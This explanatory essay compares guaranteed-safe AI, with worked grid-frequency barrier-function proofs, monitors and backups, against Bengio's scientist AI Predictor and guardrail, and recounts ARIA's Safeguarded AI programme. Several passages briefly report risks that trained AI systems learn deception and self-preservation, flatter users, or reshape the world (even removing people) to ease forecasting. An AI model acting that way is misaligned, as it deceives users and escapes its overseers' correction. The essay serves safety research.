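# Combining scientist AI with guaranteed-safe AI in bounded physical systems and on open-ended questions

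## The two approaches and the kinds of problem each is built for

Guaranteed-safe AI and scientist AI are two research proposals for preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches that give an AI system a quantitative safety guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof that the system will stay within some limit. Scientist AI is a design for a system that pursues no goals and only estimates how probable statements about the world are, including statements such as "this action will injure someone". Both approaches check an AI system's actions in advance and allow an action only if the check finds the risk low enough, but the checks work differently and suit different problems.

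For example, a controller on an electricity grid has to keep the frequency of the alternating current within limits, whereas a health ministry wants to know whether a new policy would cause many deaths.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of what the AI system's actions would cause. The safety specification is a precise statement of which outcomes are acceptable, or of how probable a harmful outcome may be. The verifier is a procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification, given the world model. The AI can be any kind of system, even a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

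In Europe's electricity grid, for example, the current alternates at 50 hertz (cycles a second). When a power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls. A large enough fall can damage equipment and shut down more power stations. A controller could draw on a bank of batteries to make up the shortfall. The world model would be a set of equations linking frequency to the balance of supply and demand, plus a list of what can go wrong. The specification would be that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz.

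To illustrate the verifier's task with invented numbers, suppose that losing the largest power station makes the frequency fall by at most 0.125 hertz per second, that the batteries cover the whole shortfall within two seconds, and that the frequency starts no lower than 49.8 hertz. The frequency then falls by at most 2 × 0.125 = 0.25 hertz, so it never drops below 49.55 hertz and stays above the lower limit. A real verifier must prove that the limit holds for every state the grid can be in, often by using a certificate, a mathematical object that proves a property and is easier to check than to find.

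Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to testing because tests provide little evidence about conditions that the testers did not try. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while driving conditions stay the same. Human drivers might drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them.

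A proof has a similar weakness, but it lies in the list of failures the proof considers. If two of the largest power stations fail together, the frequency falls twice as fast and can reach 49.3 hertz. The arithmetic above was correct but left out this case. The 2024 definition therefore requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of including too much where feasible.

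The definition is looser about what counts as a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a sound bound with a proof short enough for a person to check. They regard only levels 8 to 10 as strong. But they also accept an estimated upper limit on the probability of harm, provided that the estimate converges as computing power grows. This is for cases where nobody can find a proof or formally define the harm, and the health ministry's question is one of them.

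### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. They worry that training an AI system to imitate people or maximise a reward can also teach it deception and self-preservation. A system that only explains and predicts would be less likely to learn either. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio compares such a system to a psychologist who can study a sociopath without acting like one.

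The 2025 design has one component that generates theories and another that uses them to answer questions. A theory here is one candidate explanation of how the data arise, which also gives a probability of harm for each action. The second component takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability of Y given X. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, put a single trained part, the Predictor, at the centre. The system around it has two parts that matter here:

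- The Predictor estimates how probable a statement is, given other statements and the data. Its training data keep "someone claimed X" apart from "X is true", so that it can learn from human writing without taking every claim at face value.
- The guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate the risk of harm from an action or an answer, and blocks it when the estimate is too high. A block can trigger a fallback, such as handing over to a simple backup controller.

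For the health ministry, X would describe the country and the policy, and Y might be "the policy will cause at least 1,000 additional deaths within two years". The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to write equations for a national health system first.

The Predictor is meant to approximate a posterior, which is the probability of a statement or theory after taking the evidence into account. Suppose the policy replaces most clinic visits with telephone calls for people with chronic illnesses, and there are only two theories about what would follow. One is that patients would get much the same care as before, and the other is that many of them would put off reporting new symptoms until they were seriously ill.

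The calculation starts from a prior, the probability of each theory before the new evidence comes in. Let it be 90% for "same care" and 10% for "delay". The ministry then tries the policy in one region, and emergency admissions rise. The likelihood is the probability of seeing that evidence if a given theory is true. Admissions fluctuate anyway, so let it be 20% under "same care" and 80% under "delay". Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and divides by the total:

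P(delay | admissions rose) = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31

One trial has raised the probability of "delay" from 10% to about 31%. Suppose the chance of 1,000 additional deaths is 1% under "same care" and 50% under "delay". Weighting each chance by the probability of its theory gives a probability of harm before the trial of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 6%. After the trial, it is 0.69 × 0.01 + 0.31 × 0.5, or about 16%. A guardrail with a 10% threshold would have allowed the policy before the trial but would block it now. If a second, independent region showed the same rise, the probability of harm would increase to about 32%.

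These probabilities depend on which theories are on the list. If admissions rose because of a bad influenza season, which neither theory mentions, Bayes' rule would still divide all the probability between two theories that miss the cause. A real Predictor would have to weigh far more than two theories and could only approximate the posterior. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues accept that even the exact posterior can be wrong if there is too little data or the prior is bad. Their safety argument concerns a narrower danger, that the Predictor develops hidden goals. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes that argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes.

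The two approaches support different kinds of claim. The grid engineer can claim that no disturbance on the list will push the frequency out of its limits. The ministry gets a probability of 16%, which may be reasonable whether or not a disaster follows.

### Where the proposals came from

The two proposals developed together, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, contributed to both. In February 2024, his *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* warned against superintelligent systems that make confidently wrong predictions about harm. That year he also co-wrote the guaranteed-safe AI paper with David Dalrymple and others, which lists his proposal among the central examples of guaranteed-safe approaches. On that paper's definition, scientist AI is one way of pursuing guaranteed-safe AI, with a weaker form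 of guarantee. Bengio, Dalrymple, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark trace the paper to the AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, where they discovered how similar their research agendas were.

Dalrymple was then leading Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. In August 2024, ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* announced Bengio's appointment to an advisory post in the programme.

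Yoshua Bengio no longer appears to hold his position at ARIA. In November 2026 his website listed his positions at the university, the Mila research institute and LawZero, along with the chair of the International AI Safety Report, but nothing at ARIA. The team list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page does not include him either. The £59 million programme has meanwhile turned towards cybersecurity. Dalrymple had handed it over to Nora Ammann, another author of the guaranteed-safe paper, by April 2026, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026).

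Scientist AI is now being developed at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that Bengio launched in June 2025. LawZero (2025) reported that it had a technical team of more than 15 researchers at launch and had received early donations from the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy and others.

### Five tests of a bounded domain

A proof needs a problem that people can pin down in advance. A bounded domain is a setting whose relevant variables, actions and disturbances someone can list beforehand and give limits. Five tests make this more concrete:

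1. Operators can measure the state of the system, accurately and fast enough to act on it.
2. Engineers know the dynamics, that is, how the state changes in response to actions and events.
3. The disturbances have limits.
4. Someone can write down the harm in terms of things the world model contains.
5. A safe fallback exists for the moment when the check blocks an action or the model turns out to be wrong.

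The grid controller passes all five. Instruments measure frequency many times a second, the physics of generators is well understood, and the size of the largest power station caps how much supply can be lost suddenly. The harm is a frequency outside the limits. If the batteries fail to respond, simple relays can disconnect some customers before the whole grid goes down.

The health policy does badly. Statistics on illness arrive late and are incomplete. No accepted equations describe how patients and doctors respond to a new rule, and an epidemic, a strike or a change of government could alter the result. Even "many deaths" is hard to define, because the ministry cares about deaths that the policy causes, and counting those means comparing the country with how it would have been without the policy. The ministry can keep the old policy as a fallback, but that is safe only if the old policy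 isn't causing more deaths than the new one would.

The policy question is an open-world question, one whose answer may depend on facts, people or events that nobody has listed in advance. Most real cases lie somewhere between it and the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss driverless cars and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, where a supplier must avoid making sequences that could help someone produce a pathogen. A rough scoring of the four cases looks like this:

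| Test | Grid frequency | Driverless car | DNA screening | Health policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable state | Yes | Partly: sensors miss hidden people | Yes: the supplier has the sequence | Partly, and late |
| Known dynamics | Yes | For the car, not for other road users | Partly: biology has gaps | No |
| Limited disturbances | Yes, for equipment failures | No | No: customers can disguise orders | No |
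| Harm in writing | Yes | Largely: collisions | For known pathogens | Only with a theory of what causes what |
| Safe fallback | Yes | Usually: slow down and stop | Yes: refuse the order | Doubtful |

A whole system can do better on these tests than its parts do. Engineers can specify that the car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what counts as recognising one correctly. The fifth test matters for the car because switching off the controller at speed would itself be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want monitors that check, while the car is driving, whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that relies on weaker assumptions.

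Scores can also change depending on the question. The grid passes the third test as long as the disturbances are equipment failures, but it may not if they include attacks. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple points out that power grids now use the internet for connections that once ran over dedicated wires, which exposes them to attack, and an attacker could target more than one power station. The time span matters too. A grid is a bounded domain over the next ten seconds but not over ten years, because by then its state will depend on what people build, buy and vote for.

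These mixed cases are the reason to consider joining the two approaches. *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) calls scientist AI and independent verification complementary: the Predictor anticipates risks, and the verification and operational controls around it add further layers of protection. That is a good argument for having both, but it doesn't settle which problems they should be combined on. A verifier may need little help from a Predictor on the grid. On the health policy, it may have only the Predictor's estimates to work with, and any conclusion proved from a doubtful estimate is itself doubtful.

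## How safety is proved for a controller, and which domains have been tried

On the grid, a verifier can work without a Predictor. For a simple frequency controller, an engineer chooses the state variables, writes down the dynamics, sets limits on the disturbances and states the specification. She then finds a certificate, checks it, and runs the controller alongside a monitor and a backup controller.

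### Proving a limit on frequency

This example uses a different grid from the earlier one, again with invented numbers. The grid has 10 gigawatts (GW) of generators, and its frequency must never fall below 49.2 hertz.

The state variables are the quantities that the proof has to track. Two are enough here: the frequency f, in hertz, and the power p that the batteries supply, in gigawatts.

The dynamics follow from the energy stored in the spinning generators. A grid's inertia constant is the number of seconds for which that energy could supply the grid's full capacity. With an inertia constant of 5 seconds, the store is 5 s × 10 GW = 50 gigajoules (GJ). Any shortfall in supply comes out of this store. The stored energy depends on the square of the generators' speed, so losing 1% of the speed releases about 2% of the energy. Near 50 hertz, that gives:

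rate of change of f = −(50 Hz × shortfall) / (2 × 50 GJ) = −0.5 × shortfall in GW

Losing a 500-megawatt power station therefore makes the frequency fall at first by 0.25 hertz per second. At that rate, the 0.8 hertz margin between 50 and 49.2 hertz would be gone in 3.2 seconds if nothing responded.

The batteries can respond. Suppose their output can be anything from zero to 0.5 GW and can change by up to 0.25 GW per second. If d is the supply that the grid has lost and u is the rate at which the controller changes the batteries' output, the whole model is:

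rate of change of f = 0.5 × (p − d)

rate of change of p = u, with u between −0.25 and 0.25

The disturbance d is limited to between 0 and 0.5 GW. The specification is that f stays at or above 49.2 hertz.

Watching f alone isn't enough to guarantee this. At 49.21 hertz the grid still meets the specification, but if the batteries are idle and a large power station has just failed, nothing can stop the frequency from crossing the limit a moment later. The proof has to rule out states like that as well as states that are already unsafe.

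A barrier function does this. It gives every state x a number B(x), and it has to meet three conditions:

1. B(x) < 0 in every unsafe state.
2. B(x) ≥ 0 in every starting state.
3. Wherever B(x) ≥ 0, the controller has a permitted action u such that ∇B(x) · F(x, u, d) ≥ −α(B(x)) for every permitted disturbance d.

In the third condition, F(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes, so the left-hand side is the rate at which B changes. α is any increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while it is well above zero, but the controller must be able to stop the fall by the time B reaches zero. If the grid starts with B at or above zero, the controller can therefore keep it there and out of the unsafe states, where B is negative by condition 1.

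*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (2026) applies essentially the same definition as condition 3 to grid frequency, apart from the disturbance term. Engineers call a set of states "forward invariant" if the system never leaves it. In *Distributed Frequency Control for Multi-Area Power Systems Considering Transient Frequency Safety* (2025), proving that a safety set is forward invariant amounts to proving that the frequency always stays within its bounds.

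Finding a barrier function usually takes some insight or a lot of computing. Here, it helps to ask how much further the frequency could fall if the batteries ramped up at full speed from now on. In the worst case the shortfall is 0.5 − p. The batteries need (0.5 − p) / 0.25 seconds to close it, and over that time it averages half its initial size. Multiplying these together with the 0.5 from the dynamics gives a further fall of (0.5 − p)² hertz. Subtracting that from the present margin gives:

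B = f − 49.2 − (0.5 − p)²

Checking it is easier. B is negative whenever f is below 49.2, because a square is never negative. At the start, with f = 50 and idle batteries, B is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. For the third condition, let the batteries ramp up at full speed, so that u = 0.25:

rate of change of B = 0.5 × (p − d) + 2 × (0.5 − p) × 0.25 = 0.5 × (0.5 − d)

This is never negative when d is at most 0.5, and the same formula holds once the batteries reach full output. A person can check the proof in a few minutes, which puts it at level 10, the top of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for verifiers.

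The certificate guarantees that, within the model, a controller that ramps up in time will keep the frequency at or above 49.2 hertz for any loss of up to 500 megawatts. The loss can come at any moment, all at once or in pieces.

The proof gives no guarantee for a loss of 600 megawatts. The last formula becomes 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.05, so B falls even when the batteries ramp up as fast as they can. In the model, the frequency would cross the limit after about 11 seconds. On a real grid it might not, because other power stations could have raised their output by then, but the proof doesn't cover that.

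The guarantee also depends on the batteries having 500 megawatts available. *Frequency Control and Disturbance Containment Using Grid-Forming Embedded Storage Networks* (2024) describes a simpler scheme, in which each storage unit's barrier function is the gap between the local frequency and the lower limit. When the frequency drops too low, the unit raises its power to bring the frequency back up, but only as far as its spare power allows. If half the batteries in the worked example were flat, the 0.5 in the formula for B would be wrong, and the certificate would be worthless even though the algebra was correct. A full proof would also need to track the energy left in the batteries and add a barrier function for the upper frequency limit.

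### The monitor and the backup controller

The barrier function is still useful after the proof is done, because a monitor can compute B from measurements many times a second. While B is well above zero, the main controller can do almost anything with the batteries, such as buying and selling power for profit. When B gets close to zero, the monitor switches to a backup controller that only ramps up at full speed.

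Suppose the grid loses 500 megawatts and the main controller leaves the batteries idle. B reaches zero 2.2 seconds after the failure, when the frequency is 49.45 hertz. The backup has to start by then, even though the frequency would not reach its limit for another second. If measuring and switching take 0.2 seconds, B could fall by up to 0.1 during that delay, because the main controller might be lowering the batteries' output. The monitor should therefore switch to the backup at B = 0.1 rather than zero.

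ARIA's May 2026 programme thesis describes systems with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, whose combined behaviour has a certificate. In this arrangement the safety proof concerns only the monitor and the backup, so nobody has to prove anything about the main controller.

A monitor can also check whether the world model still holds. On this grid the frequency should never fall faster than 0.25 hertz per second. If it does, either the grid has lost more than 500 megawatts or it is storing less than 50 gigajoules of kinetic energy, perhaps because solar panels have replaced heavy spinning generators. In either case the certificate no longer applies, and the grid has to rely on the relays that disconnect some customers. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several layers of backup, each meeting a smaller core specification. The relays' specification is to prevent a total blackout.

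In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) recommend guards and backups for AI systems generally and are doubtful about proving things about the AI itself. Safety engineers often want critical systems to fail less than once in a billion demands. Testing can't establish a rate that low, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They call proposals for guaranteed-safe AI "speculative".

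This disagreement hardly matters for a frequency controller, since both sides could put the proof in the guard, which needs little more than a frequency meter. It matters more for driverless cars, because a guard that prevents collisions has to locate other vehicles, and that usually takes machine learning too. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest putting successively simpler guards around that guard, until the last is a conventional system that engineers can fully check.

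### When the disturbances are random

A hard limit doesn't suit every disturbance. A wind farm's output varies constantly, and requiring a proof that covers every conceivable sequence of gusts might rule out any affordable controller. If engineers know how the variations are distributed, they can aim for a limit on the probability of failure instead.

The certificate for this is called a supermartingale, which is a random quantity whose expected value never rises. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use one for systems that must reach a goal without entering an unsafe state on the way. They look for a function V and a number β that meet four conditions:

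1. V(x) ≥ 0 in every state.
2. V(x) ≤ 1 in every starting state.
3. V(x) ≥ β in every unsafe state.
4. In all states outside the goal and the unsafe region, the expected rate of change of V is negative.

It then follows that the system reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β.

To see why, let q be the probability that the system enters the unsafe region before it reaches the goal. V is at least β when that happens and never negative otherwise, so its average at the end is at least q × β. But V starts at 1 or less and falls on average, so q × β can't be more than 1. With β = 20, the probability of failure is at most 1/20, or 5%. Because V falls steadily on average, the system must also eventually reach one of the two regions.

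The barrier function for the grid needed only a limit on the loss of supply, but a supermartingale needs accurate probabilities. If the wind is gustier than the equations assume, the true risk may be above 5% even though the proof is valid.

### Certificates for neural controllers

For most systems nobody can work out a certificate by hand, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. They sample many states, penalise the network wherever it violates a condition, and repeat. The conditions have to hold in every state, but a network can meet them in all the sampled states and still violate them in others. Trained networks often violate them even in sampled states. When Kong and colleagues tested pre-trained certificates on large new samples, every one violated a condition at least once.

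Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) check a trained barrier function region by region in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*. They divide the state space into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each region they compute simple upper and lower bounds on the network's output, its slope and the system's dynamics. If even the worst values within those bounds satisfy the conditions, the region passes. If even the best values violate them, the network isn't a valid certificate. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to tell, and the program splits the region in two and checks each half.

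Researchers used a new method to certify neural barrier functions for six test systems with two to four state variables, including a drone avoiding an obstacle and a cart balancing a pole. The checks took between 1.7 seconds and 36 minutes on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card, and the hardest one covered about three million regions. An older method using a general-purpose solver took 11 and 30 minutes on two of the problems, where the new method took less than six seconds, and it ran out of time on two others.

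For a system with a control input, such a certificate establishes that a safe action exists in every state. Something still has to make the controller take it. Kong and colleagues go further and train a neural controller and its certificate together. They build the bounds into the training itself, so that once the training error reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere and needs no separate check. Their results include the following, where the guarantee is the probability of reaching the goal without entering an unsafe state:

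| System | State variables | Computing time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, with a new controller | 2 | 5 minutes | At least 95% |
| Lorenz system (a standard example of chaos), with a new controller | 3 | 4 hours | At least 95% |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, with a new controller | 3 | 23 hours | At least 95% |
| Artificial noisy system, certificate only | 3 | 11 minutes | At least 95% |
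| The same | 4 | 71 minutes | At least 95% |
| The same | 5 | 32 hours | At least 95% |
| The same, checked by sampling | 10 | 94 seconds | Above 99.99%, but with a gap in the proof |

The aircraft result is the most impressive because the XV-15 was a real NASA machine. The controller flies a model of it from near-hover to forward flight under random disturbances. In simulations, all the new controllers succeeded every time, so the 95% figure is probably conservative.

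The artificial system is more useful for judging how well the method scales. Adding a fourth state variable made the computation about seven times longer, and adding a fifth made it another 27 times longer. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and Kong and colleagues put the practical limit at around five variables. The grid model in the worked example has two variables only because it treats all the generators as turning at the same speed. A model with a separate speed for each generator could easily have hundreds.

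Sampling gets around this but gives a weaker guarantee. For the ten-variable system, Kong and colleagues drew a million random states and adjusted the certificate until it met the conditions at all of them. By statistical theory, it is then nearly certain that the conditions hold in all but a small part of the state space, at most 0.013% of it if the samples are evenly spread. The risk of failure could still be higher than 0.013%, because a controller might spend much of its time in the part where the conditions fail and the proof doesn't apply.

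Other groups are trying to reduce the computation that checking requires. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains networks on whole sets of states rather than single points, which also makes a separate check unnecessary. The networks were tiny, with at most ten neurons per layer. The complexity they needed depended more on how complicated the dynamics were than on the number of variables, which is mildly encouraging for power grids, whose equations are numerous but familiar. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) deals with networks made of many flat pieces joined together. Most of the computing time went on listing the pieces rather than proving anything about them.

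Engineers can also avoid large state spaces by breaking up the problem. In the storage scheme from 2024, each unit measures its own frequency and applies its own barrier function, so no certificate has to cover the whole grid. The hard part is then showing that hundreds of units acting separately won't disturb one another.

In its thesis, ARIA accepts that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. It proposes using AI for the hard task of finding certificates and a small, trusted program to check them. This plan has not yet produced a result for a grid of realistic size, but the published certificates show that it works for machines with a handful of state variables.

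### How good the model and the specification are

All of these proofs take the equations as given. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore grade world models and safety specifications separately from verifiers, according to how much safety each kind would provide if someone managed to build it. World models run from level 0 to level 5:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Any assumptions about the world are hidden in the training data and the design of the AI system. |
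| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A trained system that generates probabilistic models of cause and effect. People can test whether it gives enough credence to models that scientists have proposed. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic models of cause and effect, perhaps written with AI help, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the basic laws of physics. |
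| 5 | None, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. |

Level 5, at the top of the list, makes sense for some software. For example, a proof that a program always sorts its input correctly doesn't depend on the weather or on what people do. Few physical systems allow a proof like this.

Specifications run from level 0 to level 7:

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. |
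| 1 | A group of human judges decides by intuition and preference. |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language, which a black-box AI system interprets. |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express. |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand in for some human concepts. |
| 5 | Formal rules assembled from parts that AI has written and humans have audited. |
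| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties that take great effort to express. |
| 7 | A complete account of everything humans might want, in every context. |

"The frequency stays at or above 49.2 hertz" is a level 3 specification. The level of the grid's world model is less clear. Dalrymple and colleagues put models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. But they define level 4 as requiring a formal link to the laws of physics, and the two-line grid model is supported only by an argument about stored energy, so level 3 seems fairer.

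Scientist AI ranks lower. Dalrymple and colleagues place Bengio's idea of learning a probability distribution over theories at level 2, or at level 4 if the model passes additional checks. A Predictor that itself determines what counts as "serious harm" would also be at about level 2 on the specification scale. A low level isn't a reason to reject Scientist AI, because on many questions nobody has a higher-level alternative.

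One system can combine models of different levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using the strongest models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for interactions with people, who can be modelled as a set of possible behaviours. If the grid also supplied a million electric cars, engineers could keep the audited equations for the generators and use a cruder model of when drivers plug in. If the proof assumes that the cars' total demand stays below 2 GW, the guarantee is only as reliable as that assumption, however exact the rest of the model is.

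### The domains ARIA tried

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the largest attempt to take this method from test systems to working infrastructure. Its August 2024 call for applications offered £5.4 million to about ten teams. ARIA wanted to counter the claim that guaranteed-safe AI would add no economic value beyond that of ordinary AI. It hoped that an operator would be using such a system in practice by 2028.

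The call's criteria overlap with the five tests of a bounded domain. ARIA looked for problems with no unsolved science at their core, where people could make detailed enough measurements and where small differences at the start didn't dominate the outcome. It also wanted problems that came in simple and complex versions, and an existing controller or forecast to compare against. Besides grids and railway signals, its candidates included clinical trials, telecoms networks, epidemics and construction projects. Several of those depend heavily on how people behave and probably would not have met ARIA's own criteria.

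In the first phase, teams were to find out what users needed, gather data, write models and specifications by hand, and design test problems of increasing difficulty. AI tools for writing the models would come in a second phase, when two to four teams would share more than £8 million to build a proof of concept and then a usable product.

Nine teams took part, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Oxford led two of the projects. One, SAGEflex, concerns the millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries that Britain's grid will have to coordinate. Multi-agent reinforcement learning could let each device make its own decisions while working with the others, but grid operators haven't adopted it because it lacks safety guarantees. The team set out to produce rigorous safety specifications, a series of test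 problems and a software platform for comparing solutions. The other project aimed to use probabilistic models and PRISM, an established verification tool, to check AI systems that manage business processes.

SAILS (Safeguarded AI for Logistics and Supply Chain Management) works on the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of supply-chain processes with mathematical models, and then identified the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners to build and test some of these.

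The published accounts of these three projects describe models, specifications and plans, which were the purpose of the first phase, but no certified controller. The programme has therefore not yet shown whether a supply chain, for example, can have a world model good enough to support a proof. Interviews can reveal how a supply chain normally works, but listing everything that might go wrong with it is much harder than listing the power stations on a grid.

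In November 2025, before the second phase began, ARIA abandoned a competition to award £18 million to a single organisation to develop the programme's machine learning. In an interview with ARIA that month, Dalrymple said that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have most of the necessary skills anyway, and that the competition would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA redirected the money to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs.

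ARIA then also cancelled the second phase of cyber-physical applications. These applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying powerful AI than giving everyone access to a general-purpose chatbot. The plan assumed that companies might hold back AI with dangerous uses, and ARIA concluded from events that this assumption was wrong. It let the first-phase projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

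The May 2026 thesis adds a political reason. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers, but it now thinks timely international agreement is less likely, so it wants to make society more resilient instead. It is starting with software, where AI has made attacks easier and the need is urgent. Dalrymple had also argued that feedback comes faster in information technology than in physical infrastructure. His leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

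This reverses a decision from 2024, when the programme set verified software aside in its call for applications because AI researchers already regarded it as possible and valuable. The call also noted that software suits a simplified version of the method, because the world model is already implicit in the logic of the specification. The programme has therefore moved to a domain where the world model, one of the hardest parts of the proof, is much easier to provide. There is a good precedent in HACMS, an earlier American defence programme in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with a crew.

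ARIA changed its plan before the phase that would have tested the cyber-physical aim, so there is no controller, successful or failed, to learn from. The change therefore doesn't show that the aim failed. None of ARIA's stated reasons is that the proofs turned out to be too hard or the models too poor, though a funder may prefer to describe a change of plan in flattering terms.

ARIA still lists energy, transport, telecoms, supply chains and medical devices as later targets, once the tools have matured. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and ARIA expects others to build the most important applications after that. It has left open whether to hold another call for applications in 2027. In August 2026, ARIA listed 15 of the programme's 22 theory projects as active, including one at the University of Birmingham that extends supermartingale certificates to more complicated specifications.

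## How scientist AI estimates harm on open-ended questions

The grid controller needed two state variables and a limit on how much supply could fail. Nobody can write a comparable model of a vaccination programme. Suppose mobile teams vaccinate children against measles in remote villages, and the health ministry wants to replace them with fixed clinics. Would the change cause more than 1,000 deaths in its first year? The answer depends on how far parents will travel, where the virus is spreading, whether the clinics' refrigerators work, and perhaps on something nobody at the ministry has thought of.

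Bengio and colleagues designed scientist AI for open-world questions like this one. Their 2026 paper gives definitions, requirements and proofs for a system that LawZero is still building, so the steps below describe how it is designed to work. The numbers in the vaccine example are invented.

### Rewriting the sources

Most of the evidence on the vaccine question is what people have said or written, such as ministry reports, news articles and parents' complaints. A language model trained to continue such texts learns what people would say about the clinics, which may differ from what will happen there. The design therefore starts with a program that rewrites every source as one of two kinds of record. A factual observation records a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proven statement. A communication act records only that someone made a claim, along with who, where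 and when. The program treats sources as communication acts by default.

| Source | Record after rewriting | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator log | "The thermometer in clinic 12 read 9 °C at noon on 3 May." | Factual observation |
| Press release | "The ministry stated on 10 May: the clinics will reach every child." | Communication act |
| Online post | "A parent wrote on 14 May: the nearest clinic is a day's walk away." | Communication act |

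The press release is now evidence that the ministry claimed the clinics will reach every child. The Predictor still has to give a probability that they will. If a hundred newspapers repeat the claim, that probability need not rise much, because the newspapers may all have copied the press release. The names and dates let the Predictor learn which sources tend to be right.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit with a podcast, that engineers would classify the records one database at a time, so nobody has to judge each sentence. He expects a small percentage of errors to make little difference. That is plausible for scattered errors, but if engineers treat the national death register as a direct measurement and remote villages seldom report their dead, thousands of records will be wrong in the same direction. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program has to achieve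 but don't supply the program.

### The Predictor and the Explainer

The theories here are causal models of the world, written in ordinary language, mathematics or code, and the prior favours those with short descriptions. The Predictor has to approximate the posterior. LawZero plans to train a neural network to do this by reducing a loss, a measure of error that is zero only if every answer matches the posterior.

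To find out what the change would cause, the ministry needs one estimate of what would happen if it brought in the clinics and another of what would happen if it kept the mobile teams. Comparing districts that already have clinics with those that don't could mislead it, because the districts with clinics may also have better roads. The design therefore distinguishes between observing that something has happened and intervening to make it happen.

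The network can answer directly or use the Explainer, a second trained component that proposes hidden causes. These are statements that nobody has observed to be true or false but that would help explain the evidence or settle the question. The Explainer must list any claim a source makes, here "the clinics will reach every child", and can add others, such as "many families won't make the journey" and "measles will reach the region this year". The Predictor then gives each statement a probability.

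Suppose it gives 30% to the statement about families and 40% to the one about measles, and treats the two as independent. Both are then true with a probability of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the chance of more than 1,000 measles deaths is 50% when both are true and 1% otherwise, the overall estimate is:

0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.01 ≈ 0.07

So the Predictor's answer is 7% with the clinics. Suppose it is 1% with the mobile teams. A real system would average over many such sets of causes. An official can read the list and dispute the 30%, which she couldn't do with a bare number from a neural network. She should also check whether the list omits any causes. If no statement mentions refrigerators, the risk of spoiled vaccine must be included in the 50% and the 1%, which the Predictor estimated without input from the Explainer.

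Bengio and colleagues add a training rule they call consequence invariance, which forbids rewarding or selecting a Predictor because of what happens after it answers. Suppose LawZero has two versions of a Predictor, and fewer children die in the districts that consulted the first. LawZero may not choose the first version for that reason, but it may add the new death records to the data for a later training run, where they count as evidence like any other.

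The rule responds to an old worry about AI systems that only answer questions. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts can do better by making the future easier to forecast, and Bengio pointed out to 80,000 Hours that a world without people would be very predictable. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery by today's assistants to a similar cause, since training them to please users makes them sensitive to the effects of their own answers.

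### The guardrail

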